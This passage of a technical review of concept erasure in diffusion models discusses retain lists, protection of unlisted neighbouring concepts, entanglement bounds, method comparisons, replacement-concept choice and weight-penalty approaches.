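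### Lists that contain none of the tested names

Lee and colleagues' comparison of retain lists contains a more useful held-out test than their main results do. Two of the lists they tried for CPE included no celebrity names from the pool. One held 100 phrases similar in meaning to "celebrities", and the other held COCO captions. With either list, the 100 celebrities to keep were in effect unlisted.

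| Retain list while erasing 50 celebrities | Celebrities to keep, recognised | CLIP score, erased celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 18.32 |
| COCO captions | 81.6 | 20.35 |
| Phrases about celebrities | 83.5 | 20.58 |
| Similar celebrities and phrases | 88.3 | 20.79 |
| Original model | 90.9 | 34.49 |

The phrases raised recognition by 11 points over no list, and adding similar celebrities raised it by another five, so about 70 per cent of the total gain came without naming anyone. Captions gave more than half of the total gain. Names still matter for the last few points of recognition, which are the hardest to protect and probably come from the people most like the targets.

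Part of the gain may come from weaker erasure. The detector recognised almost none of the erased celebrities with any of the lists, but their CLIP score was about two points lower without a list, so the version without one had erased more. The tested method also uses a gate, and a list may generalise less well in methods without a gate.

SPM's results suggest the same thing. When SPM erased Mickey, its randomly sampled embeddings protected Snoopy, an unlisted concept, though weaker erasure may have contributed here too.

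George, Murata and colleagues (2026) controlled erasure strength better in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, which also compares 13 methods. They erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls and Van Gogh's style. At each step, their method trains the model to preserve the ten related concepts whose noise predictions are closest to the target's, along with some random general prompts. It also penalises changes to the weights.

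The team compared the full method with a version that kept the penalty but dropped the retained prompts. After ten erasures, both versions scored 0.92 for removing the targets, as judged by a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy on related concepts was 0.74 with the retained prompts and 0.39 without them. On unrelated concepts, it was 0.87 with them and 0.78 without. The retained prompts therefore protected other concepts without weakening erasure, and they helped related concepts more than unrelated ones.

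It is less clear whether that protection extended to unlisted neighbours. George and colleagues used new prompts for testing, but a new prompt can still contain a listed concept. If "peach" was on the list when the team erased "apple", a new sentence about a peach would test whether the protection works in another context, not whether it covers an unlisted fruit such as a pear. George and colleagues don't say that the related concepts they tested were absent from the list.

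### An experiment that would settle the question

A cleaner test would compare neighbours that are equally at risk and differ only in whether they are on the list. It could work as follows:

1. **Measure the risk.** Erase the target without a list, and measure the damage to 20 of its neighbours.
2. **Split them at random.** Pair neighbours that suffered similar damage, and toss a coin to put one of each pair in group A and the other in group B.
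3. **Erase twice more.** Protect group A in one run and group B in the other, starting from the original model each time.
4. **Match the erasures.** Adjust the strength of erasure until the target is equally hard to recognise in all three runs.
5. **Test with new pictures.** Score every neighbour in every run, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Each neighbour then has three scores: one when it is listed, one when only the other group is listed, and one when there is no list. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the protection that reaches unlisted neighbours is

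$$T=\frac{A_{\text{unlisted}}-A_{\text{no list}}}{A_{\text{listed}}-A_{\text{no list}}}.$$

A $T$ of 1 would mean unlisted neighbours benefit as much as listed ones, and a $T$ of 0 would mean they don't benefit at all. For example, if accuracy is 40 per cent with no list, 90 per cent for listed neighbours and 65 per cent for unlisted ones, $T$ is 0.5. A negative value would mean listing some neighbours makes the others worse, which is mathematically possible with null-space edits. The formula is useful only when the list clearly helps the listed neighbours, because otherwise it divides by a number close to zero.

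Methods need to be compared at the same erasure strength, because a method can score well on neighbouring concepts by erasing less. When Lee and colleagues gave the retain term in CPE 100 times its usual weight, recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept rose from 88.3 to 90.3 per cent. But the erased celebrities reappeared in 34.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 0.4 per cent at the usual weight.

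The worst result matters because an average can improve while one neighbour gets much worse, as would happen if listing the English springer rescued nine breeds and ruined a tenth. New pictures are needed because some neighbours will look badly damaged in the first run by chance, and would seem to recover when tested again even if the list did nothing.

None of the studies discussed here has run this whole experiment. *CRCE* comes closest, because it left some of the neighbours its language model suggested off its list of protected concepts. ESD, which has no such list, did roughly similar damage to both groups, so they were at similar risk without protection.

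Recognition was 11 points higher with CRCE than with ESD for the listed neighbours and 10 points higher for the held-back ones. Using each group's own ESD score as the baseline gives a $T$ of about 0.9, which is encouraging for lists of closely related everyday objects. But CRCE differs from ESD in more than its list of protected concepts. It also uses a list of synonyms to erase, and it erased more strongly. The figures are averages over 20 objects, so the list could have made recognition worse for an individual neighbour even though the average rose.

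The missing experiment would need relatively few pictures. Testing one target with 100 pictures of each of 20 neighbours would take 2,000 pictures from the original model and 6,000 from the three edited ones, plus some for measuring risk beforehand and matching the erasures. A standard test on 30,000 COCO captions uses several times as many for a single edited model. With 100 pictures, a neighbour's measured accuracy of 80 per cent would be uncertain by about eight points either way, which is precise enough to detect a neighbour that the model had largely lost.

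## Does a longer list help, and what does it cost?

Protection spreads only partly from listed concepts to unlisted ones, so listing more concepts helps at first. But a longer list constrains the edit more, and protecting concepts close to the target can restore the target itself. There may also be a limit to what any list can protect, because the image generator represents the target and its neighbours with overlapping activations.

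### Running out of directions

For a null-space edit, the first cost is a matter of counting. If the columns of $C_0$ are the listed embeddings and $d$ is the number of dimensions in an embedding, the number of directions left for the edit is

$$d-\text{rank}(C_0).$$

The rank is the number of independent directions the list covers. Each entry that isn't a linear combination of the others raises the rank by one. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings have 768 dimensions, so 500 independent entries leave 268 for the edit. With 768 independent entries, any edit would change at least one of them.

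Real lists get this long. Before filtering, Li and colleagues' lists of characters and artistic styles each had well over 1,000 entries, with one embedding per concept. A method that protected every token separately could run out of directions after 77 ten-token captions.

SPEED gets around the limit by treating nearly empty directions as empty. For a direction $u$ of length 1, it looks at the total

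$$\sum_j (c_j\cdot u)^2,$$

which adds up the squared components of all listed concepts $c_j$ along $u$. When erasing a few characters or artists, SPEED is free to edit the singular directions for which this total is below 0.1. A listed concept can therefore have a component of up to about 0.32 in a direction that the edit changes. For celebrities, where the list starts with only 100 names, the cut-off is 0.0001.

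Every new entry can only add to these totals, so a longer list leaves fewer directions below a fixed cut-off. The editor must then accept a weaker erasure or raise the cut-off, which lets the edit disturb the listed concepts. Li and colleagues illustrate this with images from an earlier null-space method, in which the concepts to keep stay intact when the list is short but deteriorate as it grows.

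Their Van Gogh test shows that the null-space edit can lose much of its guarantee with the full list of styles. It changed four other artists' styles more than UCE did, with an average FID of 50.4 against 44.5, although UCE doesn't guarantee that listed concepts stay unchanged. UCE also erased Van Gogh less, which explains some of the difference.

Filtering the list helped, but a very weak filter made the erasure less complete, and a very strict one left too few artists protected. SPEED also makes altered copies of each entry. Raising the number of copies from one to ten reduced the changes to other artists, but raising it from ten to twenty increased them.

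Li and colleagues say the extra copies narrow the null space. The copies add at most one new dimension, so the narrowing probably happens because each near-copy raises the totals and can push another direction over the cut-off.

Fine-tuning has no such limit on dimensions, but with the same number of training steps, a longer list leaves fewer steps for each concept.

### How the erased cat came back

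Amara and colleagues tested the effect of adding similar concepts to the retain list when erasing "cat". They compared a model that had no explicit retain list to models whose lists grew by one entry at a time, such as "tiger" or "panther". They also tried a list of unrelated concepts ("house", "elephant" and "boat").

Listing unrelated concepts didn't prevent visible flaws in pictures of the cat's neighbours. Listing similar concepts helped the model keep the neighbours' general form, but the pictures were still worse than the original model's. The erasure worked with no list, but as the team added more similar concepts, prompts for a cat produced pictures that looked increasingly like a cat.

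This evidence is mainly example pictures. The paper gives no table of how often the cat returned, and its discussion doesn't name the erasure method. Each list also contained all the earlier entries, so the pictures don't show whether the number of entries or their closeness to a cat made the difference. A clearer test would add the same number of unrelated concepts and check whether the cat still returned.

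Kim and colleagues mined a list of words from pictures of nudity, and the unfiltered list also led to more leakage than the filtered one. But the filters both shortened the list and removed the words closest to the target, so closeness rather than length could again explain the result.

The algebra of UCE shows how similar entries can bring a target back gradually. With one target $t$, the edit moves the target's key or value only part of the way to its replacement's. The fraction is

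$$\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad s=t^T\Big(\sum_{j}c_jc_j^T+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}t .$$

Here $c_j$ are the listed embeddings and $\lambda$ weights the penalty on change. Each listed concept that overlaps with the target lowers $s$. As a rough example, suppose every embedding has length 1, each listed neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 to the target and 0.85 to the other neighbours, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Listed neighbours | How far the target moves towards its replacement |
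|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Adding any number of unrelated entries with no overlap would leave these figures unchanged. So in this example, closeness causes the leakage, and adding more close entries makes it worse. The effect depends on $\lambda$ relative to the squared length of the embeddings. With longer embeddings or a smaller $\lambda$, the target would move further, and the edit would have to be larger.

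### Overlap inside the image generator

Both drawbacks discussed so far depend on the erasure method. *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, from September 2026, argues that some damage is unavoidable with any method, and therefore with any list of protected concepts.

The argument concerns activations at one cross-attention layer and one denoising step. For each prompt $p$, averaging the layer's output gives a vector $\Phi(p)$. A concept's region $R_c$ is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose pictures contain the concept, thickened to include every point within a distance $\rho$. For a target $t$, the entanglement coefficient is

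$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\big(R_t\cap\bigcup_{c\neq t}R_c\big)}{\text{vol}(R_t)},$$

the share of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover.

Nobody can compute such volumes directly, so the team estimates $\kappa$ from samples. It records activations for 50 prompts about the target and 50 about each neighbour. For each neighbour, it then counts the target activations that are close to at least one of that neighbour's activations. Two activations are close if they are no further apart than two of the target's own activations typically are.

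The theorem relates two quantities. The first, $\varepsilon$, is an upper limit on the chance that any prompt still produces the target after the erasure. The second, $\gamma$, is an upper limit on the average distance by which the erasure moves the activations of prompts about other concepts. The bound is

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

It rests on two stated assumptions:

1. **Smoothness.** If two activations are a distance $x$ apart, the chances that their pictures contain the target differ by at most $Lx$. This must hold for the original model, the edited model and comparisons between them.
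2. **Minimum movement.** A successful erasure moves the activation of every prompt in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$.

The proof starts with a prompt in the target's region, which produces the target with certainty before the erasure and with probability at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. By the smoothness assumption, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Other concepts share a fraction $\kappa$ of that region, so the activations of their prompts in the shared part must move too. Averaging over the other concepts gives the bound.

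The team estimates $L$ at 0.174. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the target's activations must move by at least 5.5. For "horse", with a $\kappa$ of 0.81, the activations of other concepts would have to move by at least 4.4 on average. For "castle", with a $\kappa$ of 0.27, the minimum is 1.5. The formula doesn't include a retain list, so if the bound is right, a list can shift damage between concepts but can't bring the average below this minimum.

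### Does the proof work?

The last step of the proof treats the coefficient $\kappa$, which is a share of the target's region, as if it were the same as $\gamma$, which is an average over other concepts' prompts. For example, ordinary cats might cover all of Grumpy Cat's region, which would make $\kappa$ equal to 1. But very few prompts about cats would land in that small region, so an erasure could remove Grumpy Cat and leave nearly all other cats alone.

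The paper's appendix fills this gap with a third assumption, that the share of other concepts' prompts landing in the overlap is at least $\kappa$. It suggests this holds when prompts are spread evenly over their concepts' regions. Even then, the share would depend on the volume of the other concepts' regions, which could be many times that of the target's region.

The gap can be large, as it is for "horse". Of the 64 other concepts in the team's main vocabulary, seven count as neighbours of "horse", and the team describes the overlap with the rest as negligible. If every prompt about those seven landed in the region for "horse", that would be 11 per cent of all prompts about other concepts, far short of 81 per cent. The same argument could support a bound based on the share of prompts that actually land in the overlap, but the minimum damage averaged over all concepts would be much smaller.

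The second assumption, as the proof uses it, may also fail for an eraser that reads the prompt. If "a donkey in a field" and "a horse in a field" produce nearby activations, a gate could still change the model's response to the horse prompt but not to the donkey prompt. The proof requires both activations to move, because it extends the minimum movement from prompts that produce the target to every activation within a distance $\rho$ of one of theirs.

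Smoothness alone doesn't justify that extension. If a donkey prompt lies within $\rho$ of a horse prompt, smoothness guarantees only that it produces a horse with probability at least $1-L\rho$. Preventing it from producing a horse would require a movement of $(1-\varepsilon)/L-\rho$, which may be zero. If $L\rho$ is very small, the "donkey" prompt nearly always produces a horse, so changing it is part of erasing horses.

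As with CPE, such a gate is hard to train because it must also open for indirect requests such as "a jockey at the racetrack", which can produce a horse without naming one. A safer reading of the theorem is that erasers that treat similar activations alike will damage overlapping concepts. That still applies to many edits of a model's weights.

The experiments support the assumptions less strongly than the paper suggests. To test smoothness, the team compared pairs of prompts and found no slope above 0.174. But any finite set of pairs with different activations has a steepest slope, so this doesn't show that the limit holds for other pairs. The test also used only the original model, while the proof compares it with the edited one.

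To test for minimum movement, the team measured how far activations moved when six methods erased "horse". With TRUST, which fine-tunes the neurons most associated with the target, activations moved by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbouring concepts and 3.1 for unrelated ones. This supports the idea that movement spreads to neighbours, but an average can't show that every horse prompt moved by some minimum.

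The paper also tests the bound numerically with STEREO. If STEREO does only the minimum damage, dividing $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by the measured movement of neighbours should give the same $L$ for every target. The five values of $L$ lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which looks like strong support.

However, the theorem uses a single layer, while the team measured $\kappa$ at one layer and movement at another. The paper also reports $\kappa$ at the layer where the team measured movement, with values of 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat". Using those values with the same movements gives results from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, more than a threefold range, so the close agreement depends on combining measurements from two layers.

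The coefficient also varies with the denoising step. The targets ranked similarly across the layers and steps that the team tried, but the score for "castle" fell from 0.77 at step 10 of 50, when it was about as entangled as "cat", to 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40.

### Thirteen methods on the same targets

The trade-off could exist in practice whether or not the bound holds. The team erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 methods, then used CLIP to give each picture one of 65 labels. In the table, "target erased" is the percentage of pictures that CLIP didn't label as the target when the prompt asked for it directly. The other two columns show how much of the original model's accuracy remained. Figures are averages over the five targets, except SAeUron's, which omit "castle".

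| Method | How it erases | Target erased | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | closed-form edit | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE | closed-form edit, then a search for leaks | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| ESD | fine-tuning away from the target | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| SalUn | fine-tuning of selected weights | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| EraseDiff | fine-tuning that balances two objectives | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
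| CPE | added modules with gates | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| TRUST | fine-tuning of selected neurons | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuning against attacks | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | fine-tuning against attacks | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| SEOT | changes to the prompt's embedding | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| SAeUron | removal of selected internal features | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | steering during denoising | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
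| SAFREE | filtering of the prompt's embedding | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |

No method averages both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for neighbours. STEREO erased the targets almost completely but kept only 18 per cent of the original accuracy on neighbours. UCE preserved neighbours best but left the target recognisable in about a fifth of pictures. Twelve of the thirteen methods kept more than 85 per cent of accuracy on unrelated concepts such as "cactus" and "jellyfish", so most of the damage was to neighbours.

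Indirect prompts reveal more leakage. SEOT, which preserved neighbouring concepts well, still produced the erased concept in 24.5 per cent of images when prompts described the concept's usual surroundings without naming it. The rate was 3.5 per cent for STEREO and 58.7 per cent for the original model.

Some individual results are better than the averages. AdvUnlearn erased "castle" completely and kept 83 per cent of accuracy on its neighbours, while SEOT scored 98 on both measures. In a further test of four methods on five more targets, ESD scored 97.9 and 81.3 on the same measures for "snake". "Castle" and "snake" have the two lowest coefficients of the ten targets, which fits the paper's argument.

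The comparison shows little about what a retain list can achieve, because the team ran UCE with no listed concepts and didn't test any method with lists of different lengths. Elsewhere, methods built around lists of close neighbours have passed both marks, FADE with the Welsh springer spaniel and *CRCE* on average over 20 objects. Those results come from the papers that introduced the methods, but they suggest that higher scores than these thirteen may be possible.

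The trade-off also looks different on newer models. The team applied versions of ESD to SDXL, a larger model related to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and to FLUX, which processes text and image together.

| Target | v1.4: erased | v1.4: neighbours kept | SDXL: erased | SDXL: neighbours kept | FLUX: erased | FLUX: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 66 | 87.4 | 99 | 90.9 | 83 | 37.8 |
| castle | 88 | 83.0 | 91 | 85.0 | 85 | 40.5 |
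| dog | 75 | 93.5 | 77 | 77.1 | 78 | 35.6 |

On SDXL, ESD passed both marks for "cat" and "castle" despite coefficients of 0.65 and 0.72, so high overlap doesn't rule out a good result. But erasing more entangled targets on SDXL did more damage to their neighbours, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only three targets.

On FLUX, neighbours lost about 60 per cent of their accuracy, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95 per cent. FLUX has no matching cross-attention layer, and a substitute measure gave coefficients near 1 even for "airplane" and "teapot", so the team couldn't test whether overlap predicts damage on FLUX. The table also can't show which model is easiest to edit, because the ESD settings differed between models.

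### Is a puppy a neighbour of "dog"?

All these neighbour scores depend on what counts as a neighbour. In the 13-method comparison, the neighbours of "dog" are "puppy", "labrador", "husky", "beagle" and "retriever". These are all dogs, so erasing "dog" would ordinarily count as a failure if the model could still draw them.

The same problem affects the coefficient. For "horse", "mare" alone covers 0.78 of the target's activations, and all seven neighbours together cover 0.81. "Donkey" covers 0.41, "zebra" 0.30 and "mule" 0.22. A list of only those three animals would have a coefficient between 0.41 and 0.81, depending on how much they overlap.

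A broader concept would cause the opposite problem. Every picture of a horse also contains an animal, so by the paper's definition the region for "animal" covers the whole region for "horse". Adding "animal" to the other concepts would make $\kappa$ equal to 1, and adding "building" would do the same for "castle". The coefficient therefore measures entanglement only relative to a chosen set of concepts.

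EraseBench, the benchmark from Amara and colleagues, separates concepts from their neighbours differently. It counts "kitten" and "tabby" as part of "cat", "puppy" and "beagle" as part of "dog", and "polar bear" as part of "bear". The neighbours include tigers for "cat", wolves for "dog", donkeys for "horse" and pandas for "bear".

The next table applies that approach to the neighbours in the 13-method comparison. It shows the score of an ideal eraser that removes every kind of the target and changes nothing else. Sorting the names that EraseBench doesn't include, such as "cub" and "keep", required judgement.

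| Target | Kinds of the target | Other concepts | Ideal eraser's neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | none | 0 |
| bear | grizzly, polar bear, cub | panda, koala | 40 |
| horse | pony, mare, stallion, foal | donkey, zebra, mule | 43 |
| cat | kitten | lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 80 |
| castle | none | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 100 |

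The ideal eraser averages 53, so it would fail the test of keeping more than 80 per cent of neighbours. AdvUnlearn's average of 71.5 must include some pictures that should have disappeared. AdvUnlearn removed "dog" from 96 per cent of direct requests but kept 63 per cent of the accuracy on puppies and the four breeds. EraseBench found a similar gap for "cat", with CLIP still recognising 87 per cent of kittens after AdvUnlearn erased the concept. EraseBench counts those kittens as a failure to erase, but the 13-method comparison would count them as successfully preserved.

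The coefficient rises with each target from "castle" to "dog", and so does the share of neighbours that are kinds of the target. STEREO's neighbour score falls in the same order, from 32 to 2. The paper attributes the fall to entanglement, but a thorough eraser would produce the same pattern, because it would remove every neighbour that is a kind of the target.

The five additional targets help separate these explanations because nearly all their neighbours are kinds of the target, such as "cobra" for "snake" and "oak" for "tree". Their coefficients range from 0.37 to 0.83. Over that range, the four methods' average neighbour score falls only from 65.0 to 58.8. Even that small trend is hard to interpret, because the methods erased some targets much less than others.

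Some of the damage is real under either definition. STEREO scored 27.6 for the neighbours of "cat", so even if its accuracy on kittens fell to zero, it kept at most 35 per cent of its accuracy on lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs on average. It also lost two-thirds of its accuracy on the neighbours of "castle", none of which is simply another name for a castle.

For a retain list, separating variants of the target from other concepts matters more than length. A search for concepts whose activations overlap with those of "dog" would put "puppy" and "labrador" on the list, and the retain term would protect what the editor wanted to erase. Those names belong with the targets. When Amara and colleagues erased such variants together with the main concept, the score for freedom from visible flaws was 78.3, compared with 71.9 for the main concept alone. Adding unrelated targets instead gave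 71.4.

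## What can be done when the things to keep cannot all be listed?

No retain list is complete, and researchers keep finding kinds of damage that nobody had anticipated. ESD had been public for almost two years when Amara and colleagues reported that it and four other published methods harmed binomial partners, such as "key" when the target is "lock". The flower names that turned into pictures of people were also discovered only after ESD and Receler were public. Someone writing a retain list in 2023 would have had little reason to include either kind of concept, and today's catalogue of relations probably has gaps too.

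### Low average damage, or no serious damage anywhere

An editor may want to keep average damage low, so that a prompt drawn at random from some source, such as the prompts users type, works about as well as before. Another goal is to avoid serious damage to any concept worth keeping, however rarely anyone asks for it.

These aims can favour different edits. Suppose one erasure ruins 10 dog breeds out of 1,000 concepts and leaves the other 990 alone, while another makes all 1,000 fail 2 per cent more often. The first does less damage on average (1 per cent), but anyone who wants one of those 10 breeds would much prefer the second.

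The average also depends on which concepts it covers and how much each one counts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* gives every concept except the target equal weight. If an erasure ruins seven neighbours and nothing else, the average loss is 11 per cent over 64 other concepts but only 0.7 per cent over 1,000. Weighting concepts by how often users type them would also change the average, because rarely typed ones such as "oboe" would hardly count.

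A retain list can serve the first aim well. If its entries are a large random sample from the right source, the retain term estimates the average damage, and an edit that keeps this term low should also do little damage on average to new prompts from that source. A list is less suited to the second aim because it protects only concepts that someone thought of or a search could find. Adversarial preservation comes closest to meeting this aim, but it searches at most 100 candidate words.

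### How much a random sample can prove

Suppose an editor tests 100 entries drawn at random from CLIP's vocabulary after an erasure, and the model still draws all of them. If the erasure had ruined a share $p$ of the vocabulary, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

The editor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. But 3 per cent of the vocabulary's 49,408 entries is still about 1,480 entries. The table shows how many random entries must survive to support a stronger claim with the same confidence.

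| Claim about the vocabulary | Entries to test, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,480 ruined | 100 |
| Fewer than 100 ruined | about 1,460 |
| Fewer than 10 ruined | about 12,800 |
| None ruined | about 46,900 |

To rule out a single ruined entry, the editor has to test 95 per cent of the vocabulary. At 200 pictures per entry, that means generating over nine million pictures for each edited model.

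Local damage is especially easy to miss. If an erasure ruins 20 entries, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 96 per cent of the time.

The bound also covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. A test that finds no damage to single tokens doesn't show that combinations of tokens, such as "English springer" and "blue chair", are preserved. The editor needs a fresh sample, because the model may have learned to preserve the exact entries on its retain list.

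Designers of reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn rewards, also can't list everything an agent shouldn't break. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalised actions that changed the agent's ability to pursue randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. In worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, preserving the agent's ability to pursue one random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. The comparison with concept erasure is this report's own. In both settings, random probes can protect things that nobody named, as SPM's sampled embeddings did for Snoopy. But a random goal may depend on much of the agent's surroundings, while a random prompt rarely involves the few breeds that erasing a spaniel damages. Random probes should therefore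 help more against broad damage than against the loss of a few neighbouring concepts, and they give no worst-case guarantee.

### Replacing the target with something close to it

A smaller edit should do less damage to other concepts, listed or not, and one way to make the edit smaller is to choose a replacement close to the target. In a closed-form edit with no retain list, each other concept moves in proportion to $\|W(c^*-c)\|$, the distance between the replacement's key or value and the target's. As a rough example, if all embeddings have length 1 and $W$ preserves distances, a replacement with a similarity of 0.5 to the target is a distance of 1 away, and one with a similarity of 0.9 is about 0.45 away. Switching from the first to the second would reduce every other concept's movement by more than half.

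Bui and colleagues tested this idea in their 2025 study of 25 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For one target in each of the five groups, they tried seven replacements: a synonym, two related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

- **The synonym** changed other concepts least but was the worst at erasing the target.
- **A close relative** gave the best preservation among the replacements that worked, and did so in all five groups. Examples are "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" and "moving van" for "garbage truck".
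- **Unrelated concepts** did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

The team's method, AGE, searches for a replacement for the target during training and also uses it as the retained concept. It looks for a concept that the edit disturbs, which favours relatives of the target. The concept's output must also differ from the edited model's output for the target, which rules out synonyms. In the test that erased five Imagenette classes at once, a classifier's top guess was right for 73.6 per cent of pictures of the other classes. That was 18 points above adversarial preservation, which uses a neutral replacement, and four points below the original model. The two methods erased the target classes almost equally well, so much of AGE's gain probably comes from the replacement.

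Two other results seem to contradict this. The supplement to *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* reports that Concept Ablation preserved neighbouring breeds worse when it replaced "Welsh springer spaniel" with "English springer" instead of "dog". Amara and colleagues replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", and found that the edited models still generated other concepts poorly.

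The spaniel result conflicts less than it seems to, because the two erasures weren't equally strong. With "English springer" as the replacement, the supplement gives a combined score of 69.4, the harmonic mean of erasure and retention. Given how well the neighbours survived, this implies that the classifier still recognised the target in about 20 per cent of pictures. With "dog", it recognised the target in 37 per cent, and the combined score works out at 64.8. The closer replacement therefore lowered the neighbours' score by five points but nearly halved how often the target was recognised, which gave it the better balance. The supplement compares the 69.4 only with the 96.0 of its own method, FADE, which also protects five neighbours.

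Two differences in method may explain the rest. Concept Ablation usually also trains on pictures of the replacement, so choosing "dog" may have protected dogs in general. Bui's team used a lenient top-five test, so a setter that came to look somewhat like a spaniel could still pass.

Amara's team tested something else. Post-Impressionism is a broad category rather than a concept closely related to Van Gogh, and "Internet meme" doesn't describe what a cat looks like. The team also judged the quality of example pictures, which can drop even when a classifier still recognises the subject.

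A more controlled comparison is the SELECT test in which Zhang and colleagues varied only the replacement for ten targets. They scored each result by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau},1\right)(1-D),$$

where $S$ is how strongly the edit suppressed the target, $\tau$ is the strength that counts as sufficient, and $D$ is the damage to other concepts. Erasing beyond the threshold earns no extra credit, so a method can't win by being needlessly aggressive. Siblings of the target had the best average score. In a wider test with 100 concepts of each kind, the choice of replacement mattered more for artistic styles and objects than for celebrities.

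Using a sibling as the replacement doesn't always improve preservation much, though. In SELECT's test on nine objects with SPEED, its main benefit was more complete erasure. The target was still recognisable in 0.5 per cent of pictures with the sibling, compared with 35.6 per cent with a general replacement such as "sky". Neighbours were recognisable in 92.5 per cent of pictures with the sibling and 91.6 per cent with the general replacement. The sibling version also had a better retain list, so the sibling itself may have contributed less than that 0.9-point gain.

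Recent methods use different rules to choose a replacement for the erased concept. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model pick the target's immediate parent category, or a clearly different concept if no good parent exists. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* uses "person" for celebrities, "dressed person" for nudity and "laptop" for MacBook. General replacements have a practical advantage for people and artists, because replacing one living painter with another would make the model imitate the second painter instead.

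The evidence favours replacing the target with the closest concept that isn't another name for it, as long as it is acceptable for the model to draw that concept instead. A good replacement reduces the damage to unlisted concepts, but those that overlap heavily with the target will still change more than the rest.

### Staying close to the original weights

Some methods use no retained prompts at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, replace the retain term with a penalty on the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$:

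$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

One argument against relying on a list of concepts to keep is that a small list can't represent everything a model learned from its enormous training set, and may accidentally reteach the concept being erased. A penalty on the weights avoids both problems.

The penalty can work against the erasure, however, so AEGIS applies it selectively. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erase term, and let $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$. When the next erasing step would take the weights further from the original, AEGIS replaces $g_e$ with

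$$g_e-\omega\,\frac{g_e\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

For example, suppose the weights have moved from the original by $(1,0)$ and the next erasing step would be $(2,-1)$. With $\omega=1$, AEGIS removes the outward part and takes the step $(0,-1)$ instead. The model can still move sideways, but its distance from the original hardly grows. AEGIS starts training with $\omega=0$, which leaves the erasure unrestricted, and raises $\omega$ as the conflict develops.

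AEGIS also aims to erase a whole group of related terms, such as "nudity", "naked" and "erotic". It searches for an embedding near the centre of the group and uses this to steer the model away from all of the terms. The table shows results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that searches for prompts to bring nudity back.

| Version | FID | Nudity recovered by attack |
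|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.70 | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.34 | 65% |
| AEGIS with COCO object names instead of the weight penalty | 18.15 | 10% |
| AEGIS with the penalty but no projection | 19.84 | 26% |
| AEGIS with $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 17.31 | 14% |
| AEGIS | 17.43 | 8% |

The weight penalty did slightly better than the list of object names on both measures. The comparison is useful but favors the penalty, because a list of everyday objects does little to protect the concepts that erasing nudity puts at risk.

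The main results for AEGIS measure the effect on other concepts only by FID and CLIP score, which can miss serious losses. STEREO lost "person" almost entirely when it erased nudity, yet its FID in the same tests as AEGIS is 18.27, not far above the original model's 16.70. AEGIS's FID of 17.43 therefore can't show that it preserves "person".

Keeping the change in the weights small limits how much the model's output changes for every concept, which no list can do, but there are theoretical reasons for caution. The penalty on weight changes treats all weights alike, even though some matter much more than others for a concept such as "person". Concepts that the model already draws poorly, such as "oboe", may fail after even a small change.

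These concerns seem justified, because in the experiment by George's team, a weight penalty alone protected related concepts far less well than the same penalty combined with retained prompts. Their penalty differs from the one in AEGIS, but the result suggests that staying close to the original weights works best as a supplement to a list of concepts to keep.

### Limiting the change over whole regions

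In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as UCE control a layer's response only at listed points. They instead limit how much the response changes over a continuous region of the layer's inputs, which can include concepts that nobody named.

BARRIER prepares the regions in three steps:

1. It records a layer's input activations for pictures of the target and finds the few directions in which they vary most.
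2. Along each direction, it marks the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Together these ranges form a box in which the edit is free to act.
3. It places one protected box where every coordinate is below the target's range, and another where every coordinate is above it.

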